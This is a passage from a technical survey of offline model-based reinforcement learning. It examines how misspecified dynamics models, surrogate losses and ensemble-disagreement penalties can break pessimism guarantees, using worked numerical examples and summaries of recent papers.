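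Suppose that in the two-action problem $b$ reaches the state with reward 1 only 1% of the time, so it is worth 0.09. The class contains two models, which make the same predictions about $a$. The first predicts that $b$ never succeeds, which is off by 0.01. The second predicts that $b$ succeeds 70% of the time, which is off by 0.69. In 1,000 tries, $b$ succeeds about ten times. The first model gave those successes probability zero, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity, while the second model's is about $-1{,}195$. The version space therefore contains only the second model, and the worst-case value of $b$ over that space is 6.3. CPPO then chooses $b$ over $a$ and loses 5.31 of the 5.4 it could have had.

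If the first model had put the success rate at 0.1% instead of zero, its log-likelihood would have been about $-70$, easily the highest. Giving every outcome a little probability therefore prevents this failure. A network that outputs a Gaussian distribution never assigns exactly zero, but the log-likelihood of a record falls with the square of its distance from the prediction, so a few records far from their predictions can still outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

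### An error that more data cannot remove

CPPO's proof can be extended to allow for a wrong class. Let $\bar P$ be any model in the class, for instance the most accurate one, and measure its error on the data distribution by the average chi-squared divergence

$$\varepsilon=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_{s'}\frac{P^\star(s'|s,a)^2}{\bar P(s'|s,a)}-1\Big].$$

This is 0 if $\bar P$ is right wherever there are data, and infinite if $\bar P$ gives zero probability to a transition that occurs there. As before, $L=\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)$.

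1. Multiply the ratios $P^\star/\bar P$ over the dataset. The product has expected value $(1+\varepsilon)^n\le e^{n\varepsilon}$, so by Markov's inequality the truth's total log-likelihood exceeds that of $\bar P$ by at most $n\varepsilon+L$, except with probability $\delta/2$.
2. The square-root argument in CPPO's proof never used realizability. It implies that no model beats the truth by more than $2L$, except with probability $\delta/2$. So $\bar P$ is at most $n\varepsilon+3L$ below the best model, and a tolerance of $\varepsilon+3L/n$ keeps it in the version space.
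3. With this wider tolerance, the square-root argument shows that every surviving model $P$ satisfies $\mathbb E_\rho[\mathrm{TV}(P,P^\star)^2]\le 6L/n+2\varepsilon$.
4. The worst-case value of the learned policy is at most its value under $\bar P$. By the simulation lemma, this exceeds the true value by at most $\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\mathbb E_{d^{\hat\pi}}[\mathrm{TV}(\bar P,P^\star)]$.

Splitting the gap into three differences as before gives

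$$V^{\pi^*}_{P^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}_{P^\star}\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}\Big(\frac{6L}{n}+2\varepsilon\Big)}+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\hat\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\bar P,P^\star)\big]\right).$$

As $n$ grows, $6L/n$ vanishes but both errors of $\bar P$ remain. The horizon factor multiplies them, and the coverage coefficient magnifies $\varepsilon$ as it does sampling error. Suppose the best model assigns a probability of 50.5% to one side of a fair coin, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.0001. With $\gamma=0.9$, $C_{\pi^*}=10$ and unlimited data, the square-root term alone adds $90\sqrt{0.002}\approx4.0$ to the bound, when the largest possible value is 10. With $\gamma=0.99$ it adds about 443, when the largest possible value is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

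The last term is a bigger problem because it averages the model's error over the states and actions that the *learned* policy visits, which the data may not cover. When the class was realizable, the version space contained the true model, so the pessimistic estimate never exceeded a policy's true value. Without realizability, $\bar P$ may be nearly perfect on the data but badly wrong in places the learned policy visits, so the guarantee needs more than data that covers the comparator. The tolerance also depends on $\varepsilon$, which the designer doesn't know.

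Recent extensions to wrong models also depend on worst-case errors. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses methods that fit a distribution over simulator settings to offline data. When no mixture of simulators matches reality, its bound adds a penalty for the total variation distance between the fitted and real dynamics, which the supporting lemma defines as the largest distance over all state-action pairs. The corresponding argument for Bayesian agents in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the largest evaluation error over all policies.

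A wrong prior is less serious than a wrong model class. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) shows that a Bayesian learner's error from misspecification often never reaches zero, however much data it receives. But if the learner's prior and the true prior give zero probability to the same sets of models, the excess error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations.

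Maximum likelihood can also fail to select the best model in the class. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) studies how to predict averages such as success probabilities. If the best function in the class has an average absolute error of $e$, the one log-likelihood selects can have an error of order $\sqrt e$, even when every candidate's predictions stay away from 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, the error can be 0.1 when 0.01 is achievable.

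The error from misspecification can also grow with sequence length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study models that generate sequences one step at a time in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even with well-behaved probabilities, maximising log-likelihood can select a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the truth, over whole sequences of $H$ steps, is about $H$ times that of the best model in the class. Any objective that sums a separate loss for each step can have this problem. Another estimator avoids it but requires a min-max optimisation that is impractical at scale. Their theorems concern policies and language models, but a learned dynamics model is also trained on one-step losses and generates its rollouts step by step.

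### One prediction for two landing points

Misspecification can be much cruder than a small error in a probability. Suppose the states are positions on a line and action $b$ lands at $-1$ or $+1$ with equal chance, both of which are worthless. Position 0 and the positions very close to it give a reward of 1 at every step, but $b$ never lands there. Action $a$ is still worth 5.4, and the data contain thousands of tries of both actions.

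The agent's dynamics head outputs a single next position, and the designer trains it to minimise the squared error. If it predicts $x$ for action $b$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12(x+1)^2=x^2+1,$$

which is smallest at $x=0$. The model therefore predicts that $b$ leads to position 0 and values it at 9. The true value is 0. Every member of an ensemble trained on these records makes nearly the same prediction, so the uncertainty penalty is close to zero. The agent chooses $b$ and loses the comparator's whole value of 5.4. More data only bring the prediction closer to 0.

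The class does contain better models. For example, a model that always predicts $+1$ is right half the time, gives $b$ its correct value of 0 and leads the agent to $a$. Minimising squared error instead selects a model whose prediction is never right.

A head that outputs a Gaussian fits mean 0 and variance 1. If positions within 0.2 of 0 are rewarded, it gives $b$ a 16% chance of landing there and an estimated value of 1.4, so the agent chooses $a$. If positions within 0.85 of 0 were rewarded, the estimate would be 5.44 and the agent would choose $b$. The true value of $b$ is 0 in both cases. A head that outputs a mixture of two narrow Gaussians, or probabilities for many small intervals, can represent both landing points and would estimate the value of $b$ at about 0.

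### The losses that deep agents use

The theorems assume models are fit by log-likelihood because, when the model class contains the true dynamics, a high likelihood guarantees the small total variation error that the rest of CPPO's proof needs. Deep agents often train on other losses, which can be small even when the value estimates are inaccurate.

| Loss | What it compares with the data | When a small loss implies accurate values |
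|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | The probability given to the recorded next state | When the class contains the truth and the data cover the policy |
| Squared error | A single predicted next state | When the dynamics are nearly deterministic and values change smoothly |
| Latent prediction | The predicted and actual output of a learned encoder | When the latent dynamics are deterministic and the encoder keeps what determines reward |
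| Multi-step reward prediction, as in MuZero | Rewards along the recorded sequence of actions | When the dynamics are deterministic and the data cover whole action sequences |

Sources disagree about how common the log-likelihood is in practice. Jiang and Xie remark that practical model-based algorithms seldom use it, while *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reliability-Guaranteed Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes maximum likelihood as the usual choice in the offline setting. The disagreement is partly about labels, because for a Gaussian with fixed variance, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the squared error. Applying a theorem requires knowing which distributions the head can output as well as the name of the loss.

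*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) examines why practitioners complain that errors compound badly in model-based methods. The simulation lemma shows that, relative to the largest possible value, the error in a policy's value grows only linearly with the horizon. Linear growth is the best possible in general, and no worse than for many value-based methods. Jiang argues that the one-step error is often of the wrong kind. Squared error between a recorded state and a single prediction does not control total variation, so the lemma's condition fails before any compounding starts. As evidence, he cites Talvitie (2017), where models of raw pixels generated configurations that the real system could never produce. Position 0 after action $b$ is such a configuration.

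**When squared error is enough.** Suppose the environment is deterministic and $b$ always lands at 1. A model that predicts 0.99 has the largest possible total variation error, because it gives the true next state no probability, but it may still be good enough for planning. Jiang shows that it is good enough if the policy's value in the learned model changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, because a prediction that is off by a distance $x$ then changes the next state's value by at most $Kx$. In linear control problems with quadratic costs, squared error coincides with maximum likelihood for Gaussian noise and the value functions are smooth, so minimizing squared error works in theory as well as in practice.

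For random dynamics, the relevant distance is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the example with two landing points, it is 1. The value in the model falls from 10 at position 0 to 0 at the landing points, so $K$ is at least 10, and the possible error in the value of $b$ is $0.9\times10\times1=9$, which is exactly the error the agent makes. Smoothness limits the effect of a small model error, but here the model error doesn't shrink. One can at least examine $K$ in practice, because it is a property of the learned model and not of the unknown environment.

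**Latent prediction.** Many agents predict the encoder's output for the next state instead of the state itself, so the encoder partly determines the target used to test it. In the original two-action problem, $b$ succeeds 40% of the time, so even a perfect encoder and model have an average log-loss of 0.67 on $b$, which is the entropy of the outcome. An encoder that gives success and failure the same representation has a loss of 0. Adding a reward loss will expose this if the two outcomes give different immediate rewards, but it may not if the difference comes later. A high latent loss can therefore result from a bad encoder or a random environment, and Jiang points out that the two cannot be distinguished from the loss alone.

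**Reward prediction.** MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model that has to predict only quantities relevant to planning, not what the next state looks like. Jiang analyses a simplified version of its loss, which starts from a recorded state, simulates the recorded actions in the model and compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. In his example, the first step leads to state A or state C with equal chance. Action L gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and action R does the opposite. In a wrong model, the first step always leads to a state B, where both actions give a reward of 1/2.

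The true model simulates its own coin flip between A and C, and half the time the result differs from the recorded one, so its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its average squared error is only 1/4, and more data doesn't change which model has the lower average error. Under the wrong model, the best policy, L in A and R in C, has a value of 1/2, but its true value is 1. A pessimistic agent that built its version space from this loss could exclude the true model even though the class contains it.

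In deterministic environments the true model does minimise the loss, but finding it may take a very large amount of data. In a second example, the data cover every policy with a density ratio of at most 2, and a wrong model differs from the true one only on one sequence of $H$ actions, for which it predicts a reward of 100 instead of 0. With $H = 20$ and two equally likely actions at each step, only about one recorded trajectory in a million would reveal the mistake, so a dataset of 10,000 trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing one. Fitting the model by log-likelihood would need far less data, because log-likelihood scores each transition separately.

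Jiang presents these examples as limits on general claims. He notes, for instance, that later work has justified the reward-prediction loss in some linear systems.

### A guarantee for models that are right only in places

No model has to be right everywhere if each good policy has some model that is right along its own path. Dong, Keramati and Brunskill proposed a method based on this idea in a 2021 workshop paper, *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, and Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) developed it in a full paper with the same title. Their algorithm scores every pair of a model $P$ and a policy $\pi$ by

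$$V_P^\pi-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s_i,a_i)}[g(s')]-g(s_i')\big)\Big|+\frac{q_P(\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

and returns the policy from the pair with the highest score. The weight $w_i$ is the ratio of the policy's occupancy in the model to the data's density, set to 0 where it exceeds a cut-off $\zeta$. The share of time that the policy spends beyond the cut-off is $q_P(\pi)$. The functions $g$ are candidate value functions, which test whether the model's predicted next states are worth as much as the recorded ones.

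CPPO takes the lowest value over many models because any single model may be wrong. Here each score subtracts the errors of its own model that are visible in the data, so each is approximately a lower bound and the algorithm can use the highest score. With two landing points, the model predicts that $b$ leads to a state worth 10, while the recorded next states are worth 0. If $\mathcal G$ contains a function with these values, the test deducts 10 from the estimate of 9, so $b$ scores at most $-1$ and the agent picks $a$.

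For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the gap to every comparator in the policy class by

$$\frac{6\,m(\pi^*)}{(1-\gamma)^3}+\frac{q(\pi^*)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\zeta\ln(2|\mathcal G||\mathcal M||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

plus two further errors described below. The three terms are misspecification, distribution mismatch and statistical error. The quantity $m(\pi^*)$ is the smallest average total variation error that any model achieves on the comparator's path, and $q(\pi^*)$ is the share of the comparator's time where its density ratio exceeds $\zeta/2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error $m$ of 0.001 adds 6 to the bound, so even this local condition is demanding.

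The dynamics error no longer depends on the learned policy's path, which fixes the main weakness of the extended CPPO bound, but the new bound has two further errors. One depends on how well $\mathcal G$ can represent the learned policy's true value function, because the test may miss a bad prediction if $\mathcal G$ represents it poorly. The other comes from estimating the density of the data. The theorem still assumes finite classes, known rewards and independent transitions.

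Dong and colleagues give another example in which fitting a model first and planning afterwards can fail, even with unlimited data and full coverage. The first action selects one of $A$ rooms, and each room has its own correct second action, which leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. Every model in the class must make the same predictions for all rooms, so it can be correct for only one. All rooms therefore look alike under any single fitted model, and a planner that breaks ties at random loses at least $\frac{(A-1)\gamma^2}{A(1-\gamma)}$. With ten rooms and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 7.29 out of a possible 8.1. Scoring models and policies together finds a room and a model that predicts it correctly.

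The experiments are encouraging but small. On datasets for two simulated robots, Dong and colleagues trained policies with five MOPO models and used the score to choose among them. For the medium-quality Hopper data, the chosen policies had a mean return of 809 with quadratic test functions, compared with 175 for standard MOPO and at most 379 for an earlier selection method. But the standard deviation across the five random seeds was 503, and on the medium-quality HalfCheetah data one version of the earlier method did better. The test functions were linear or quadratic in the state, and neural networks estimated the densities, so the theorem's conditions held approximately at best.

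### Whether a large network is close enough

Using a network large enough to approximate any reasonable function may make $\varepsilon$ negligible, but enlarging the class also raises $L$ and can raise the coverage coefficient. The version space grows accordingly. Suppose $b$ succeeds 80% of the time and the data match this rate. CPPO, with its original tolerance, will choose $b$ over $a$ only once it has excluded a success rate of 0.6. That takes 67 tries with the eleven models used earlier, 192 with a million models, and about 11 million with the log-size of a million estimated earlier for a network. The guarantee still holds for the larger class, but the agent becomes too cautious to act on good evidence.

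Wu, Jiao and colleagues, in *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, work out this trade-off for networks that represent policies and value functions. For targets of smoothness $\nu\ge1$ in $d$ dimensions, they choose a network size that grows with the data and balances approximation error against sampling error. Apart from logarithms and constants, their bound has the form

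$$n^{-\nu/(d+2\nu)}+\sqrt{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the tolerance for violations of the Bellman equation.

With HalfCheetah's 23 state and action coordinates and $\nu=2$, the first term shrinks like $n^{-2/27}$, so halving it takes about 11,600 times as much data. If the data lay near a surface of effective dimension 4, halving it would take 16 times as much, and Wu and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for such cases. Real datasets may well have this structure, which is the best argument for the reply. But the second term doesn't shrink with more data, because $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the mismatch between the value class and its own Bellman targets.

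Wu and colleagues allow successive records to depend on each other if the dependence fades quickly. They still assume smoothness and Bellman completeness, and they need the data to cover the learned policy as well as policies close to the one the objective would ideally choose. Their bound compares the pessimistic objective's values for the learned policy and that ideal choice, so it doesn't directly bound the suboptimality gap. The bound contains no dynamics model, so it isn't evidence that a network's dynamics head is nearly realizable.

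A nonparametric model becomes more flexible as the data grows, and relies on assumptions about smoothness rather than on a fixed model class. *Infinitesimal Operator World Models* (2025) uses such a model for offline learning in continuous time, and notes that recent guarantees for continuous-time learning with general function classes come without an analysis of misspecification.

A larger network does not help when the form of its output is wrong. Even with a trillion weights, a network that outputs one next position still predicts 0 for the two landing points. A larger network also does not help if the recorded state omits something that affects the outcome and that past observations would reveal, such as a motor's temperature. In that case, no function of the current recorded state alone can be the true dynamics.

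Practitioners can check for such failures by comparing the model's simulated next states with held-out records. After action $b$, the records form two clusters, while the simulated states form one cluster between them. If a head with a more flexible output distribution predicts held-out records much better, the simpler class was misspecified. Passing these checks is weaker evidence that the class contains the true dynamics, because the held-out records may not cover the states the learned policy visits.

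## Checking that the penalty bounds the error of the dynamics and reward heads

An agent whose model class doesn't contain the true dynamics can still have a guarantee if it subtracts a penalty large enough to cover the model's errors. The proofs for VI-LCB and MOPO work this way, but they don't show how to obtain a valid penalty when the model is a neural network.

### What the penalty has to cover

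Suppose the dynamics head gives the model $\hat P$ and the reward head gives the estimate $\hat r$. At any one state-action pair, the learned backup of a value function $\hat V$ differs from the true backup by

$$\big|\hat r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\hat P}\hat V-r-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{P^\star}\hat V\big|\ \le\ |\hat r-r|+\gamma B\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,P^\star).$$

Here $B$ is the highest value of $\hat V$ minus its lowest. If the agent keeps $\hat V$ within the possible values, $B$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. A penalty at least as large as the right-hand side is valid.

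MOPO evaluates whole policies in the learned model, so it needs a version of this bound for a policy's value. We can get one by replacing one head at a time:

$$V^\pi_{P^\star,r}-V^\pi_{\hat P,\hat r}=\big(V^\pi_{P^\star,r}-V^\pi_{\hat P,r}\big)+\big(V^\pi_{\hat P,r}-V^\pi_{\hat P,\hat r}\big).$$

The first bracket is the dynamics error, which the simulation lemma bounds by $\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\mathbb E_{\hat d^\pi}[\mathrm{TV}]$. The dynamics are the same in the second bracket, so the policy visits the same state-action pairs and only the rewards differ. This gives $\frac1{1-\gamma}\mathbb E_{\hat d^\pi}[r-\hat r]$, the added term for a learned reward. If $e(s,a)$ bounds the reward error and $u(s,a)$ bounds the total variation error, the agent should subtract $e+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}u$ from each predicted reward. MOPO's theorem then holds with this penalty in place of the old one.

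For the same penalty, the dynamics head must be much more accurate than the reward head. With $\gamma=0.9$, a total variation error of 0.01 requires a penalty of 0.09, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it requires 0.99, nearly the whole range of the reward. A reward error of 0.01 requires a penalty of 0.01 in both cases.

A reward error still adds up when the agent encounters it at every step. Suppose the dynamics head in the two-action problem has the correct success rate for $b$, 0.4, but the reward head predicts 0.35 instead of 0 for the state $b$ reaches when it fails. The estimated value of $b$ is then $9\times(0.4+0.6\times0.35)=5.49$, so the agent prefers it to $a$.

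### What deep agents subtract instead

The agent knows neither $P^\star$ nor $r$, so it cannot compute these errors. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common substitute as $\hat r-\lambda u$, where $u$ is now an uncertainty estimate from the networks themselves. Several versions of $u$ are in use:

- **The largest predicted variance.** Each member of the ensemble outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next state, and $u$ is the largest variance among them. MOPO's experiments use this version.
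- **Disagreement of the means.** MOReL's experiments take the largest distance between two members' mean predictions. Other agents take the standard deviation of the means.
- **The ensemble variance.** If member $i$ predicts mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, this is $\frac1N\sum_i(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)-\bar\mu^2$. It combines predicted noise with disagreement.
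- **Disagreement about the Bellman target.** Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, ask each dynamics model how much the next state is worth according to the value head. They keep the $k$ models with the lowest answers and give the lowest ones the most weight.

Most of these quantities measure distances between states, in metres or radians, while the theorem requires a bound on the error in value, so the multiplier $\lambda$ has to convert between them. If the dynamics are deterministic and $\hat V$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, $\lambda$ must be at least $\gamma K$ even when $u$ is exactly right. Lin and colleagues' version avoids the conversion because it compares values directly.

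Another problem with predicted variance is that it measures randomness in the environment, not the model's error. If $b$ succeeds 80% of the time, a perfect model predicts a variance of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ whether $b$ has been tried five times or five million. A penalty proportional to this variance would never shrink, and with a large enough multiplier the agent would never choose $b$, although it is worth 7.2.

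Lin and colleagues prove that if the ensemble contains the true dynamics, their estimate is pessimistic on average, up to an excess that grows with $\ln k$ and disappears only for $k=1$. This condition is stronger than realizability, because one of the few trained networks must equal the true dynamics, while realizability only requires that some network with that architecture could. Lin and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet with good data coverage and a large pool of models.

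### Why the members can agree on a mistake

Let $f_i$ be member $i$'s prediction of some number, $\bar f$ the average prediction and $f^\star$ the truth. Then

$$\frac1N\sum_i(f_i-f^\star)^2=\frac1N\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2+(\bar f-f^\star)^2.$$

Disagreement between ensemble members measures the first term on the right. The second term is the error that all members share, which cannot be detected from the ensemble's output.

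In a typical ensemble, the members differ only in their random initial weights and the order in which they see the data, so their disagreement measures how much the result varies between training runs. It doesn't reveal error caused by an unlucky sample, because every member learns from the same records. It also doesn't reveal misspecification. In the example with two landing points, every member predicts position 0, where $b$ never lands. Sharing an encoder makes the members even more similar.

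In the two-action problem, suppose five ensemble members estimate the success rate of $b$ as 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. Their standard deviation is about 0.014, but the true rate is 0.4. Each unit of success rate is worth 9, so the penalised value of $b$ is $9\times(0.8-0.014\lambda)$. $\lambda$ must exceed about 14 to bring this below the 5.4 of action $a$, and about 28 to cover the actual error of 0.4. Using the lowest estimate instead of a penalty doesn't help, because the value of $b$ would still be $9\times0.78\approx7.0$.

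| Uncertainty estimate for $b$ | Size | Multiplier that changes the choice | Multiplier that covers the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the five members | 0.014 | 14 | 28 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.04 | 5 | 10 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.17 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation if each member resamples the five tries | 0.18 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Hoeffding width for five tries | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

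Resampling helps because the number of successes in the training data then varies between ensemble members, so the spread of their predictions reflects the uncertainty left after only five tries. But if all five tries had succeeded, every resample would be identical and the spread would be 0, while the Hoeffding width would still be 0.55.

The table assumes the agent subtracts nothing from $a$, but in practice the same multiplier applies to both actions. If the members' estimates of $a$'s value have a standard deviation of 0.05, the multiplier needed to change the choice rises from 14 to about 23. If the members disagree about $a$ as much as about $b$, no multiplier changes the choice. A larger $\lambda$ can correct a penalty that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not one that ranks the errors wrongly.

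### Early tests: the ranking is fair

In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues objected early on that penalty methods assume an oracle for model error, and that deep networks' uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. They dropped the explicit penalty and trained the value head to give lower values to simulated pairs than to recorded ones.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well existing penalties tracked true error on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using two kinds of unfamiliar data. For the transfer test, they trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and evaluated it on datasets that other policies had collected. The harder test used policies that exploit the model. Lu and colleagues trained policies in the model without a penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and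 used them to generate trajectories in the model. They then loaded each state and action from these trajectories into the real simulator to get the correct next state.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations between penalty and squared error, where 1 means that the penalty orders the errors perfectly.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
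|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

For HalfCheetah, every useful penalty ranks errors less well on the states visited by a policy that exploits the model, where pessimism matters most. Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties detect sudden large errors during a rollout. For the worst 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25, so on average about three flags in four were false. The penalties were worse at detecting distance from the data than dynamics errors, which is not necessarily a fault, because a model can be accurate far from its training data.

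A rank correlation does not change if every penalty is divided by a hundred. These results therefore support using disagreement to compare state-action pairs, but they do not show whether it bounds the error. The environments were also deterministic, so there was no need to distinguish randomness in the environment from the model's lack of knowledge.

### A lower bound that turned out to be optimistic

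Other agents put the ensemble in the value head, training several $Q$ networks and using the mean minus the standard deviation of their estimates as a lower bound. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that the result depends on what each network bootstraps from. With independent targets, each network uses its own estimate of the next value. With shared targets, which were the more common choice, all networks use the ensemble's lower bound.

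They analysed infinitely wide networks that differ only in their initial weights. Let the matrix $C$ hold the weights with which the prediction at each next state depends on the training targets, and let $M=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$ collect the effect of repeated backups. Let $\delta_i$ be the part of network $i$'s random initial output that fitting the data does not remove. After many rounds, the amounts subtracted are

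$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(M\delta_i)^2\big]}\ \text{ with independent targets,}\qquad M\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\delta_i^2\big]}\ \text{ with shared targets,}$$

where the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. A square root cannot be negative, so independent targets always lower the estimate. But $C$ can have negative entries, and then $M$ can turn the shared penalty into a bonus. For instance, suppose the prediction at one pair depends on the target at another with weight $-0.5$, and the standard deviations of $\delta_i$ are 0.2 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no other dependence, the shared penalty at the first pair is $0.2-0.9\times0.5\times1=-0.25$. Lowering the other pair's target has raised this pair's prediction.

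Ghasemipour and colleagues checked that this can happen with finite data. They used linear value functions, states and actions with 30 coordinates each, five episodes of five steps, and $\gamma=0.5$. They ran 1,000 random seeds and discarded runs in which repeated fitting could diverge. In 221 runs, the supposed lower bound was above the ensemble's mean for at least one state-action pair. In benchmark mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, agents with shared targets failed completely, while 64 networks with independent targets scored 73 and 71 on the two largest mazes.

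Independent targets guarantee only that the estimate lies below the ensemble's mean, which may be far above the true value. Neither formula contains the recorded rewards, so rewards that are high by chance raise the mean without raising the penalty. The five-member example fails in the same way.

### Recent tests: the scale is wrong

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) still uses disagreement as a penalty, in a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. It presents the variance across five ensemble members as an estimate of the model's epistemic uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the released model on ten recorded 20-second episodes.

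The members' standard deviation ranked the errors well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 over 100 simulated steps, but it was too small. At a single step from a true recorded state, the average error was 8.3 times the standard deviation. Only 16% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps.

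The theorems depend on the one-step figure, since the simulation lemma already accounts for how one-step errors add up. Multiplying the penalty by 6.6 would cover only about two thirds of the errors, and a valid penalty has to cover practically all of them.

Part of the growth over longer rollouts occurred because the released code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to all five members, so their trajectories never diverge. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. In a one-step comparison using only four independent trajectories, five fully separate networks were closer to calibrated than five heads on one trunk, though their errors were still larger than their disagreement implied.

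Singh also found that each member's predicted variance had collapsed towards zero, and traced this to the loss. The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the recorded state $y$. For predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the robot is. The system doesn't use this variance in its penalty, but an agent with a MOPO-style penalty and the same loss would end up subtracting almost nothing. Someone who reads only the description, which credits the variance with capturing the environment's noise, would not notice.

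Rescaling only partly corrected the released model's standard deviations. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. The share of errors within one standard deviation was about right, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two, compared with 95% for a Gaussian. The rest were large errors, which are the ones a penalty fails to bound. The study covers one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, and Singh trained no policy, so we don't know how much reward is lost when the scale is wrong. The released model may also have been trained on the test episodes.

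*UNIQ* (2026) is more favourable to deep ensembles and treats their spread as a reliable signal in unfamiliar regions, but it too notes that the scale depends on the task. It therefore normalises the spread by conformal calibration, using a multiplier set from the errors on held-out records. The usual guarantee of such methods covers new records that resemble the held-out ones, but the learned policy may lead the agent to situations that do not resemble them.

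### The reward head

When the data contain the rewards, the reward head's error is statistical, and an agent can penalise it like the dynamics error. With few states, this adds little to the penalty. The Hoeffding penalty for unknown dynamics is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the confidence width for the state-action pair. An unknown reward adds one more width, for a total of $\frac1{1-\gamma}$ widths, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the penalty rises from 9 widths to 10.

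Deep agents often don't account for the reward head's error. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), each of 100 networks predicts both the next state and the reward, but the analysis assumes that all models share one reward function. *MOBODY* (2025) lets the reward depend on the next state. During simulation the reward head receives a predicted next state, so an error in the dynamics also becomes an error in the reward. To prepare the reward head for this, the method trains it on both predicted and recorded next states, but the penalty comes from seven dynamics models and doesn't measure the reward head's own errors. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does include a reward penalty, which is the largest difference between two ensemble members' reward predictions, summed over the game's players.

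Disagreement about rewards, like disagreement about dynamics, misses errors that all ensemble members share. Suppose one record in a thousand shows a crash with reward 0 and all the others show reward 1. A head that predicts 1 everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.001. If all members learn to predict 1 everywhere, the penalty is zero and the agent has no incentive to avoid the crash.

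### When the labels measure the wrong thing

So far the recorded rewards were correct. If they measure something other than what the designer wants, every ensemble member learns the wrong quantity, and more data only makes the members agree more closely. Suppose a faulty sensor records reward 1 in the state reached when action $b$ fails. Then $b$ appears to be worth 9 whether or not it fails. The ensemble fits these labels perfectly and its disagreement is zero. Its predictions also match the held-out records, because those come from the same sensor. The agent chooses $b$ and loses 1.8.

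The theorem still holds, but for the labels. If $\tilde r$ is the labelled reward, the true gap is

$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\hat\pi}=\big(V_{\tilde r}^{\pi^*}-V_{\tilde r}^{\hat\pi}\big)+\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}[r-\tilde r]-\mathbb E_{d^{\hat\pi}}[r-\tilde r]\Big).$$

Pessimism controls only the first bracket. In the sensor example that bracket is $5.4-9=-3.6$, which looks excellent, and the label errors add 5.4.

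Pessimistic agents can nevertheless do well in experiments with badly wrong reward labels. Li, Misra and colleagues (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on D4RL robots and on robot-arm tasks. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or their negatives. On several datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated robots that must move without falling, the provably pessimistic algorithms still learned good policies. In a few cases, these policies beat those trained on the true reward.

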